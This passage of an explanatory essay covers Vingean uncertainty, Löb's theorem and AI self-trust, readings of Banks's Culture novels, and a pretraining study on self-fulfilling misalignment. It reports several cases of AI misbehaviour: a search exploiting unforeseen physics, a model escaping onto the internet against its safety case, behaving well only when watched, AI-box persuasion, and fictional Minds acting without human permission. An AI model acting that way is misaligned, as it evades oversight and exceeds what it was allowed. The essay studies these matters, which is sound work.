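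Vingean uncertainty means a forecaster is unsure what a smarter agent will do but fairly sure what the result will be. Arbital adds that people can also recognise good methods without knowing what they are for. Somebody who found a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it moved electricity efficiently and that somebody very clever had built it, without knowing its purpose. The definition meets an objection Hanson and Bostrom raised in 1998, that "unknowable" was far too strong a word for superintelligence.

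### When prediction takes equal skill

Vinge's Principle is the claim that you cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, because if you could, you would be as smart yourself. If you always knew where Deep Blue would move, you could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. The principle doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, because anyone who has learned the right replies can always draw, and even a superintelligence has no better moves to surprise them with.

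The argument also assumes that the predictor gets no help. A reader commented on the Arbital page that a person could run Deep Blue's program by hand, on paper, and so predict every move. That is true in theory, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its search. A second copy of the machine could predict the moves in time, and its owner would need no chess skill. So the principle applies to people working unaided in the time available. Sullivan's 1996 argument that a person with enough paper can follow any computation doesn't refute it.

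The principle also doesn't rule out predicting some of the moves. A beginner can predict Deep Blue's move when it has only one legal way out of check, and can often guess that it will recapture a piece. But a beginner who played these guesses would still lose even if nine in ten were right, because one bad move in ten is enough to lose a game. To match Deep Blue, they would have to guess right in the positions that decide games, where its moves are hardest to predict.

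People can check some results that they couldn't have produced. Most people can confirm that a chess position is checkmate, for example, even if they could never have forced it. Vinge's Principle is therefore no obstacle to the kind of oversight that mathematicians gave the AI-generated proofs of 2026, as long as the checker would recognise a bad result.

Some writers have drawn stronger conclusions from the principle than it supports. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, they could make the same decisions, which would make them as smart as the superintelligence, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. The weak step is the inference that making the same decisions requires being as smart, because a person with a copy of the machine could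 make the same decisions without being as smart. Even for an unaided person, the proof shows only that they must sometimes be wrong. Yampolskiy grants this and allows that people may predict a superintelligence better than chance.

He also concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be perfectly safe, which doesn't follow. The designers of a chess program can't predict its next move, but they can prove that the move will be legal if the program chooses only from a list of legal moves. A guarantee of safety would likewise rule out a class of actions without predicting which action the machine will take. The halting-problem argument against containment has a similar flaw. "Safe" is much harder to define than "legal", but that difficulty is separate from unpredictability.

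### Options that people don't think of

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gave a broader name to the difficulty of foreseeing an AI's actions. It calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or say sharply what it can and can't do. This is different from physically confining a machine, though anyone trying to do that should know what it might try. Whether an agent is uncontainable also depends on the setting. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board to a novice, who can't imagine everything it might play, but it is easily containable in the room because the novice knows it won't knock the board over.

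Greater intelligence is the classic cause of unpredictability, but a search that is less intelligent than a person can also find solutions no person would consider. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, recall an experiment that Bird and Layzell reported in 2002. Their program used a crude imitation of evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A machine can therefore be unpredictable without being more intelligent than the people trying to predict it.

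The radio also shows that a problem can look closed when it is not. If the experimenters had simulated the circuit using only the parts that seemed relevant, the program could not have found this solution. Yudkowsky makes the same point with noughts and crosses. Perfect play guarantees a draw unless the machine can use its own transistors as a transmitter, get onto the Internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

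In strong cognitive uncontainability, the agent knows facts we don't and uses them in strategies that we wouldn't recognise as successful even if we saw them in advance. Yudkowsky's example is an eleventh-century householder who wants a cooler house. They would see why piping in cold water from the river would work, but a drawing of an air conditioner wouldn't make sense to them because they don't know the physics behind it.

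The householder would soon change their mind if somebody switched the machine on. They could judge it this way only because an air conditioner that doesn't work does little harm. They might also learn the physics from a patient teacher, as Hanson would have pointed out. Strong uncontainability is most dangerous when people have to approve a plan in a hurry, from the drawing alone, and can't undo it.

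How often that will happen depends on how much is left to discover. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that people understand the physics of energy so well that they would probably have at least considered any method a superintelligence used to supply it. The essay also argues from chess programs that a superintelligence is not omnipotent. This is reasonable for a well-understood field. Yampolskiy quotes a similar example from Arbital's contributors, who think that even an arbitrarily clever chemist could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions.

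Human psychology is much less well understood than the behaviour of lead. Arbital's contributors point out that it is complex and that people have been surprised by the tricks that work on it. Yudkowsky's wins in the AI-box games fit this description. The contributors also ask why we think we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe, given that people in the tenth century could not have set limits on what people in the twentieth would do. That question is harder to answer when it is applied to human behaviour.

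### Approving a successor

Deep Blue's programmers did not know which moves it would play, but they knew how it searched through possible moves and compared positions, and from this they could tell that it would play to win. An AI that designs a better AI has to make the same kind of judgement, and in Good's intelligence explosion some machine has to make it at every generation. Vingean reflection is reasoning about an agent, such as one's own successor, whose exact actions one cannot predict.

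Soares and Fallenstein, both then at MIRI, thought that people would probably build a more modest system that went on to create or become a superintelligence, rather than build one directly. The safety of the final machine would depend on how well the first one reasoned about its successors. They compared a military drone with an artificial general running a whole war. Engineers can already check that the drone's software obeys certain rules of engagement, but the same methods won't work for the general, because it must invent plans that nobody has listed.

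Under Vinge's Principle, a parent cannot work out what its successor would do in each situation and check that every choice is acceptable, because a parent that could do so would already be as capable as the successor. Yet this is roughly what the standard theory of rational choice recommends, since it has an agent work out the consequences of each option and pick the one with the best average result. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on the subject, therefore criticises the standard theory as a model of the problem.

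The alternative is a general proof. A pocket calculator, for example, can add 10¹⁶ different pairs of eight-digit numbers, which is too many to test. An engineer can instead prove that the circuit adds one column correctly and passes the right carry to the next, so it adds every pair correctly. Similarly, a parent should try to prove a statement such as "for every situation and every action, if the successor takes that action in that situation, the action is safe". Logicians call a phrase like "for every" a quantifier. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the rule that the successor's actions should appear only inside quantifiers, so that the parent never has to name a specific action.

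MIRI chose to study agents that rely on formal proofs, while admitting that real agents probably wouldn't base their behaviour entirely on them. Soares and Fallenstein defended this choice with an example from the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because its moves do not follow from one another by necessity as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly, by searching the tree of possible moves. The tree is far too large for anyone to build that machine, but the idea led to practical programs. Soares and Fallenstein hoped that a theory of self-trust would be useful in the same way.

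### Löb's theorem

A parent that trusts only proofs faces a difficulty that does not depend on its intelligence. The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let P be any statement. Löb showed that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

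1. Construct a sentence S that amounts to "if T proves S, then P is true". Gödel's methods make this possible in arithmetic.
2. Suppose that T proves S. Then T also proves that it has done so, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. Together these give a proof of P. This argument can itself be carried out in T, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
3. The theorem assumes that T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Joining the two gives "if T proves S, then P is true".
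4. That is what S amounts to, so T has proved S.
5. T can therefore prove that it proves S, and from this and S itself it can prove P.

A consistent system T can't prove that everything it proves is true. If T proved "if T proves P, then P is true" for every statement P, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every P, including that 0 equals 1. T can prove this conditional only when it can already prove P, so the conditional adds no assurance.

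Suppose now that a parent takes an action only when T proves the action safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule but has more computing power and so finds more proofs. The parent can see from the design that the successor will act only on proofs of safety in T. To approve the design, it must prove in T that any action T proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, if T could prove this for every action, it would also prove every action safe, including blowing up the laboratory. So the parent must reject a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft on "tiling" agents, whose design repeats from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor.

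People don't usually get stuck here. A mathematician can believe that arithmetic is sound without having proved it, and can accept a colleague's theorem on that basis. That belief is an assumption from outside arithmetic. The obvious remedy is to let the machine make the same assumption.

### Partial ways round it

The parent can use a stronger system than its successor. Let T₁ be T with an added assumption that everything T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ with the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A parent using T₁₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten generations the line reaches plain T, which can approve no successor of this kind. Each machine also has weaker mathematics than its parent, the opposite of what self-improvement is meant to achieve. Fallenstein proposed a version that replaces the level number with a symbol whose value the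 proofs leave open, so that parent and successor can use the same system. Soares and Fallenstein describe the results of this work as partial solutions.

Trusting one's successors too readily causes a different problem, called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care which day it happens. Today's version reasons that if it leaves the button alone, tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can safely wait. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Tiling Agents* uses the paradox to illustrate that an agent may prove that an action leads to its goal and still never reach the goal.

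Soares and Fallenstein gave two answers to the objection that real agents deal in probabilities and don't need certainty. The first was that people already demand something close to proof for autopilot software, and creating a superintelligence would be more serious than flying an aeroplane. They also reported that many of the same obstacles reappear in early attempts to combine logic with probability. Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but both claims can be right because the theorem is only one of the difficulties that self-reference causes.

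No one built on Armstrong's observation for a long time. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give what they call mathematical sketches for agents that weigh outcomes by probability. By their definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version given the chance. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before learning about its situation.

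Their first result is that an agent that chooses its entire plan in a single calculation has no reason to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. This is easy to prove but shows little, because such an agent has already made all its decisions and never has to trust a later one. The more interesting results concern an agent that decides one situation at a time.

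An agent like this can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it believes that it presses red the other time, red looks better, so it can end up with $5 instead of $10. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to rewrite itself, so Demski and colleagues have to assume that such traps don't arise. Under this and several other assumptions, they show that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. It doesn't need to know what it will do later, only that its later choices will come from the same decision rule. This result finally allowed for Vinge's Principle while using the ordinary mathematics of choice.

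The other assumptions are demanding. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and cannot trigger further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they admit it almost violates Vinge's Principle. They hope further work will produce "more realistic (if still woefully unrealistic)" results.

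Logicians have also kept working on the original version. Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the most popular formal models of knowledge and belief run into the Löbian obstacle, and offers two sets of axioms that avoid it. The programme has survived as a small branch of theory, but nobody has yet used it to certify a working AI system.

### Does the machine have a goal?

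People outside MIRI doubted early on that this research would be useful. In Open Philanthropy's transcript *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Holden Karnofsky asks whether these technical problems are "likely to add value" to MIRI's future team or to anyone else. The question was fair, because the obstacle applies most directly to a machine that decides what to do by proving theorems, while the leading systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on data.

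That change matters even more for Vingean uncertainty than for Löb's theorem. Deep Blue's programmers were confident about the result because they had written the part of the program that compares positions, and nobody writes a corresponding part of a language model. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) lists other reasons why general AI systems are hard to predict, including randomness in their outputs and abilities that emerge unexpectedly from training. It adds that a system may form goals connected only very indirectly with what its developers trained it to do. A forecaster who doesn't know the system's goal can't be confident about the result, and still can't predict the individual actions that lead to it.

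Some sceptics go further and doubt that such systems have stable goals at all. Chess programs partly answer this doubt. A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* noted that most chess programs of the time carried no strategy over from one move to the next, yet still competed with the best human players. An agent can therefore get reliable results without a lasting plan, as long as it judges every new situation by the same standard. The doubt is serious where the standard itself shifts, for example with the wording of a request or during a long task, because even a skilled agent would then not reliably reach its original goal.

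Without access to the standard, people can rely on the system's record. We believe that Kasparov wants to win partly because he has won so often. A record is good evidence about a machine that has done the same kind of work thousands of times. It is weaker evidence about a machine in a new situation, and weaker still about one with a reason to behave well while people are watching. Competence then makes the problem worse. A skilled driver who secretly wanted to go somewhere else would get there just as reliably, and the passenger would confidently predict the wrong destination.

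Knowing a system's goal isn't enough to predict the side effects of how it pursues that goal. In chess only the result counts, however strange the winning moves. Outside chess, as Yampolskiy points out, countless paths lead to any desirable result and most of them are unsafe. The friend could reach the airport on time by driving along the pavement. Likewise, people who knew that OpenAI's model was trying to answer a research question could not have predicted from that alone that it would go online to do so.

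There is also some doubt about which machines the theory applies to. A reader of Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* complained that it switched between discussing extremely powerful agents and discussing ones that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The reader thought that methods of control should work across a wide range of abilities. The complaint also applies to Vingean reflection. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent which reasoned perfectly under uncertainty would also reason well about its successors. The problem is therefore most pressing for an early, fallible system, which may be brilliant at programming but poor at judging what its programs will do. Such systems don't fit well into an ordering in which every successor is simply smarter than its parent.

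The practical methods of 2026 nevertheless have something in common with MIRI's theory. A developer that writes a safety case before a training run argues that nothing the model does will cause serious harm, without listing what the model will do. That is Vingean reflection, except that people do the reasoning instead of a parent machine, and they rely on evidence instead of proof. OpenAI's safety case in September 2026 wrongly assumed that the model had no way onto the internet, and a valid proof based on the same assumption would have failed too.

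## The Culture as a picture of success, 2008 to 2026

People who wanted a picture of what life would be like if everything went well, which a safety case does not provide, have often turned to Banks. In *Amputation of Destiny*, a December post on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky (2008) observed that anyone who brings up science-fictional utopias will hear about the Culture, and that "Iain Banks is the one to beat". He argued that the Culture has a serious fault that better-behaved Minds would not fix.

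The post belongs to a series he called Fun Theory, about what would make a very long life worth living. His main objection was to the Minds, but he also had complaints about the Culture's citizens. They face little real challenge, they ask a Mind whenever they want something, and they never get any cleverer. After about four hundred years they choose to die, although he thought they obviously ought to grow into Minds themselves.

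### The Minds and the leading role

Yudkowsky explained the objection with C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, in which four children help the great lion Aslan to defeat the White Witch. Aslan musters the army before the children arrive and beats the Witch himself, so they are only along for the ride. Without him, the children would have to win their own war. Yudkowsky thought that the Minds do to the Culture's people what Aslan does to the children. His argument runs roughly as follows:

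1. A Mind can do anything a human can do, better and faster, so the Minds don't need the humans.
2. Creatures with human emotions need others to need them.
3. Humans who share a world with Minds therefore lose the leading role in their own story, however kind the Minds are.
4. Creating a conscious superintelligence is a huge step that nobody can undo.
5. A superintelligence could probably do its work without being conscious.
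6. The first one should therefore have no experiences of its own, if possible, and people can decide later whether they want Minds for neighbours.

Yudkowsky was unsure of the fifth step. He thought AI builders would need a test for which computations are people, to keep a machine that modelled human beings from accidentally creating conscious copies of them. He thought building a powerful machine without consciousness was "probably" easier than writing that test, but admitted he was still somewhat confused about the subject. A developer following his advice today would have no agreed way to check whether they had succeeded.

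Even if they could check, an unconscious machine might still do everything better than people. If being outdone hurts people, it makes little difference whether the machine is conscious. Yudkowsky must also assume that such a machine would keep out of people's way, and he did say that superintelligences should either stay off "the local playing field" or share it only with people with a different emotional makeup.

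The essay also shows how much his view had changed in ten years. In 1998 he had warned readers that he would side with the singularity against humanity if he had to choose. By the time of the essay, he refused to create, on his own authority, a being that might conclude that humanity's turn was over. He wanted the future to begin "with concern for the living".

### Whether people need to be needed

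Banks partly agreed with the second step. In a passage from *Consider Phlebas* that Yudkowsky quotes, the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within itself is "the urge not to feel useless", so it does good works among other civilisations. Yudkowsky answered that rescuing people stops giving your life meaning when you run out of victims, and that the Minds could do the rescuing faster anyway. Banks admitted to Roberts that at its worst the Culture is like the lady of the manor taking baskets of bread to the villagers, although, unlike her, it did not help to make them poor.

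Others doubted that being outdone matters so much. One reader of the post recalled a scene in *Look to Windward* in which Ziller, a composer, asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as good as his. The Mind says it could, but that this takes nothing away from him, just as helicopters don't diminish a climber's achievement. Another reader pointed out that people still hold chess competitions. Banks told Roberts that Culture citizens make art because they enjoy it, not to prove how brilliant they are, since they know almost any Mind could do better.

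Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applied the same thought to the real world in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem much bothered by it. He gave the example that he might spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster, even though someone else is far better at it. He expects people to find meaning mostly in their relationships.

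Chess offers useful real-world evidence. Machines have beaten the best players since the 1990s, and people still play. But chess players also have work and families, where others depend on them. The philosopher Joseph Heath argues in his 2017 essay *Why the Culture Wins* that a hobby cannot give a life meaning because it is optional, so nothing would change if you gave it up. He thinks most people get their main sense of achievement from work. He puts the point too strongly, since people also matter to their friends and children. But in the Culture even friends and children may not need them, because the Minds are excellent company and can look after anybody's children.

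Robin Hanson complained in the comments that Yudkowsky had merely stated his intuitions, which seemed to differ from most people's, and asked what was the point of hearing "his wish lists". Yudkowsky replied that he could not see what else would count as an argument about what is fun, besides describing a situation and letting readers notice how they feel. Hanson's objection would be serious if Yudkowsky had wanted to impose his taste on everybody, but his plan let people who would love to live among Minds create them later. Readers need not share his feelings about Aslan to see a reason for waiting, since people who hated living among Minds could not get rid of them once they existed.

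### What each side needs from the other

One reader objected that humans do need the Minds because some people will always try to seize power by force. Such attempts have ruined many societies, the reader argued, and only something like the Minds can protect everyone else. Yudkowsky had anticipated this kind of reply in the essay, and said that it makes the Minds a "necessary evil". The objection also doesn't show that the protector must be a person. An unconscious system that stopped would-be tyrants would protect people too, if somebody could build one and trust it.

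The same reader thought that the Minds might need humans too, because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. A commenter replied with an example where this fails. Suppose that in a year a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, and a human can make one of either. If the Mind divides its year equally and the human makes a widget, they produce 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, one widget more than the Mind would make alone. But the human's matter could be used to build a second Mind, and two Minds would produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets.

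Amodei expects comparative advantage to keep people's work valuable in the near future. If AI can do 90 per cent of a job, people can concentrate on the rest and become more productive. He expects this to stop working once AI is cheap enough and good enough at nearly everything. One arrangement he considers possible after that is an economy of AI systems that give people resources for whatever the systems judge worth rewarding, by a standard ultimately derived from human values. People in such an economy would depend on the machines' judgement almost as much as the Culture's citizens do.

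Yudkowsky's own remedy was for people to grow into Minds at a pace that made for good lives. A reader called Zubon pointed out that somebody would want to go first, and would then take the leading role from the rest of the species. Yudkowsky suggested that a single governing system could isolate people who grew too fast, or slow their experience of time so that nobody pulled ahead. Another reader expected the most capable people to stay in front anyway, and the others to resent it. A system that can set the speed of everybody's thoughts would also have more power over people than the Minds of the novels usually choose to exercise.

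### The part Banks assumed

Yudkowsky had been arguing since 2001 that somebody has to design goodness into an AI, but his criticism of Banks assumes that this problem has been solved. He grants that the Minds mean well and asks whether we would want them around. Banks gave several reasons for the Minds' kindness but never described how the people who built the first Mind made it kind. The Culture can therefore serve as a picture of success, but it doesn't show how to achieve it. A reader of Heath's essay wrote that we would be "very lucky indeed" to end up with something as decent as the Culture, and wished that there were reliable methods for getting there. The novels are still worth considering, because people can sensibly discuss what future they want before they know how to bring it about.

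The Culture also depends on an assumption about how fast machines improve. Yudkowsky disliked Subliming, Banks's device for removing advanced civilisations from the galaxy, because it made nonsense of the earlier books. If a civilisation could raise its own intelligence so easily, he asked, why did neither side do so to win the war in *Consider Phlebas*? He refused to accept *Excession* as part of the series, declaring that "it never happened". One reader asked how Subliming differed from Vinge's Transcend. Another answered that Vinge sets out his plot device openly at the start and doesn't try to explain it away. Both devices are weak as forecasts because they place the greatest intelligences elsewhere, so we can't learn from either whether people could live beside machines that kept improving.

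### The Culture as a dystopia

In *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, an essay that also appeared on LessWrong, BorisTheBrave (2025) doubts even that the Minds mean well. People had told BorisTheBrave that the world needs more fiction about good superintelligences, citing the Culture as an example. BorisTheBrave, who enjoys reading novels against their obvious meaning, disregards what the Culture's members say about their society unless events in the books confirm it.

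The essay starts with the Culture's humans, who outnumber the present population of Earth about 100,000 to one. Hardly any of them reject the Culture's values. Gurgeh, the champion in *The Player of Games*, is considered odd there, though people like him are common on Earth. When the Culture needs someone ruthless, it has to recruit an outsider. Nobody raises an army of clones, though the technology would allow it. BorisTheBrave concludes that the Minds control what people want, perhaps through very subtle propaganda but more probably through their genes.

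The Minds seem too varied for beings whose goodness is supposed to follow from their intelligence. The novels contain many other superintelligences that don't share the Culture's values. Some of the Culture's own Minds become Eccentric, and the others destroy the few that go rogue. BorisTheBrave infers that the Minds have not solved how to keep an AI's values fixed, and that they cannot or will not inspect one another before something goes wrong. On this reading, order depends on strength and surveillance, the Culture has locked in the values of its founding Minds, and its humans are closer to pets than to independent agents.

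The point about drifting Minds is a good one, and a serious one for anyone who hopes that many AIs will keep one another honest. "Will not" is probably more accurate than "cannot", because the Culture's taboo against reading minds would hinder an inspection. The argument that the Minds secretly control the humans is much weaker. BorisTheBrave refuses on principle to explain anything by the needs of the story, and so treats whatever Banks left out as something the Minds have suppressed. In an online discussion also titled *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025), a commenter objected that the books follow Special Circumstances because its work makes interesting stories, and that they show the Culture only in the way a James Bond film shows England.

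The essay originally cited a ship called *Absconding with Style* as evidence. BorisTheBrave had used an AI to help recall the plot of *Excession* and admitted, when a reader asked about the ship, that the AI had invented it. The essay no longer mentions the ship, and its main argument does not need it.

Banks would have rejected the reading. When Roberts asked how far his writing endorsed the Culture's point of view, he said, "Probably too much." He had tried hard to make the Culture look like the villains at the start of *Consider Phlebas*, but in the end "La Culture: c'est moi". He told CNN that he would certainly like to live there and called it "my secular heaven". These remarks show what he intended, though an author can put more into a book than he means to. The New Atlantis, an American magazine, noted the gap between Banks's talk of how "nice" the Culture is and the "hidden cruelties"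 in his plots, and attributed it partly to his having to write stories about the place.

A simpler criticism, which assumes no hidden conspiracy, came from a reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter who likes the novels. The reader wrote that the Culture's humans may be beloved pets but have no way to hold a Mind accountable. If several Minds want a war, no human can stop them. Banks shows this in *Excession*, and nothing in his defence of the Culture answers it. Whether it makes the Culture a dystopia depends on how much a person objects to being safe and happy only because someone stronger wishes it.

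### Why the Culture spreads

Heath is less interested in the Minds than in why the Culture beats its rivals. In the past, he argues, cultures competed largely by being useful. A society under military threat admired courage, an industrial society prized punctuality, and cultures that supported strong institutions grew or found imitators. He thinks this kind of competition is fading, because almost every country now accepts that it needs a market economy and a bureaucratic state. Cultures then compete on how easily they spread, like a chain letter, which persuades people to copy it whether or not it does them any good.

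In Banks's galaxy machines have solved all the practical problems, so the culture that humanoids find hardest to resist will win. The Culture reproduces through Contact, which turns other civilisations into copies of it. This work also gives the Culture's comfortable citizens something to believe in. Heath compares the Culture to the Borg, the cyborgs in *Star Trek* who absorb every people they meet, and thinks Banks has tricked his readers into sympathising with the Borg.

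The theory explains why a pleasure-loving society would keep fighting a war with 851 billion casualties. Defeat would have taken away the one thing that gave its members a purpose. But Heath goes too far when he concludes that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself. People may copy a way of life because they have seen it and rightly prefer it. One of his readers also objected that every society tries to pass itself on, including the Culture's religious enemies, so the Borg comparison could apply to either side.

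Contact works against people whom the Culture calls "carbon fascists", who believe that only human experience has value in itself. Heath points out that a society run by intelligent machines would naturally oppose them. The Minds may well be right that machines can matter morally, but they also have a personal interest in that conclusion. Heath quotes a character in *Use of Weapons* who suspects that the Culture wants machines to run every civilisation, and who adds that "fewer people want that."

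### What technology leaders took from Banks

Elon Musk has done the most to link the Culture to real companies. SpaceX lands rockets on floating platforms called *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*, after ships in *The Player of Games*. Banks's "neural lace" is a mesh that grows into the brain and links it to computers, and Musk has used the term for the sort of implant his company Neuralink is trying to make. In 2018 he called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Boucher and McAvan quote the remark in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* and add that Musk's family office is called Excession.

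Musk has also used the novels as a forecast. In a conversation transcribed in Language Log's *The future of AI*, he calls them "probably the best envisioning of a future AI". Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk, Richest Person in the World, Claims Technology Will Make Money* reports that he compared his own vision to Banks's at a US-Saudi investment forum, where he said that work would become optional, like growing vegetables in the back garden. Fortune (2026) quoted him in January as saying, "In those books, money doesn't exist." By June, SpaceX had gone public and Musk was worth more than $1.1 trillion. According to Fortune (2026), he answered "Yeah, pretty much" when Peter Diamandis asked whether money was going to lose its value just as he became a multi-trillionaire.

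Banks explained the Culture's lack of money differently. He told Roberts that he "pretty much" despised American libertarianism, and described the Culture as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons". Nobody in the Culture owns the factories. Musk has adopted Banks's vision of abundance without the common ownership that goes with it. Robots that belong to one company could make goods very cheap, but the owner would still decide who got them.

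Other executives have praised the books more briefly. Boucher and McAvan report that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning one after machines have matched human ability in general. Jeff Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite" when Amazon was planning a television version, and Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015. Boucher and McAvan also count OpenAI's Sam Altman among the declared admirers, but their evidence is that commentators often link his company to the Culture.

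Amodei made the most ambitious use of a Culture novel. Near the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, he cites Gurgeh's victory over the emperor in *The Player of Games*. The way people play the empire's game reveals their politics, so Amodei takes the victory to show that the Culture's values are a winning strategy even in a game designed by a ruthless society. He believes that fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy have the same advantage in reality, because each is hard to argue against and small decisions based on them add up. In his view, humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law as a result, at least "as a statistical tendency", and AI could take us there faster.

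Gurgeh wins because Banks wrote it that way, so the game is fictional evidence. Even within the story, it supports the conclusion poorly, because the empire falls to an opponent that is far more powerful and willing to deceive. The Minds arranged the mission, and the emperor dies when the drone guarding Gurgeh deflects a shot. Heath would add that a culture can win because it is attractive, even if it isn't right.

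Amodei's historical claim needs its own support, and he states it with some caution. The blog Continuations describes the passage as a wish to believe that reason leads humanity towards a better future, but points out the doubt in the words "if not inevitably". In a footnote, Amodei apologises for breaking his own rule of keeping science fiction out of the essay, and says it is one of the few sources of large thought experiments about the future. He thinks it is a bad sign that science fiction is so closely tied to one narrow subculture.

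### The political objection

Boucher and McAvan, who teach literature at Deakin University in Australia, think this enthusiasm serves a political purpose. In an article in tripleC, a journal that publishes criticism of digital capitalism, they argue that AI companies face a contradiction between the disruption they expect to cause soon, such as the loss of office jobs, and the abundance they promise later. The Culture appears to resolve this contradiction, because the harm seems justified if it leads to a kind and wealthy society.

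The article treats Special Circumstances, which lies, manipulates and kills for a society that condemns all three, as the key to this attitude. The good results are supposed to justify the exception. The article relates this to the political theorist Carl Schmitt's "state of exception", in which a ruler suspends the normal rules to deal with an emergency. It also objects that the novels make it seem normal for superintelligences to govern on everybody's behalf, which leaves no room for democratic politics.

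The warning about promises is sound whether or not the people making them have read Banks. People who lose their jobs next year cannot live on the abundance of a later century, and a company that expects a utopia has a reason to play down the harm done on the way there. The novels' influence is harder to judge. Boucher and McAvan show that several rich men admire Banks, but not that his books changed a decision, and they acknowledge that science fiction does not strictly determine what these men do. Much of the article is about far-right writers, and it doesn't show that they have read Banks. Boucher and McAvan suggest that Musk sees himself as the superior being in *Excession*, but they offer little evidence beyond the name of his office. They also describe his landing platforms as rockets and trace the names to the wrong novel.

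AI companies' stated policies are better evidence of whether they want to build Minds. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic says its general-access models should generally put safety first when their aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Banks's Minds would not meet this standard, since the conspirators in *Excession* ask no human for permission.

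Amodei can hold both positions consistently because the constitution is for a period in which nobody can be sure what an AI values, whereas the Culture has had thousands of years to get to know its Minds. But Banks never wrote about how a society would decide that this period of uncertainty was over.

Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have taken a firmer position. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). By that standard the Culture is a failure, however happy its people are. A public promise is only weak evidence of what a company will do under pressure, but this one makes it harder to present the Culture as the goal.

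### Stories about AI as training data

The novels may also affect machines more directly, because developers train language models on text that includes stories and arguments about AI. If most of these stories and arguments show AIs behaving badly, a model that has learned to play the part of an AI might behave badly too. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting on aims the developers did not want.

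In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The first was trained on ordinary web text and some higher-quality material. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with text about hostile non-human intelligences such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1 per cent extra of artificial documents, which showed AIs in high-stakes situations making bad choices for one version and good choices for the other.

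The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers held out the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents had not covered.

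| What the model read | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to the questions the researchers had kept back. The bad examples had much less effect. On one set of questions they raised the rate of bad choices from 45 to 51 per cent, roughly what guessing would produce, and on the other they did not raise it. The filtered model is better evidence for the worry about existing text, since it improved by 14 points on one set and 18 on the other.

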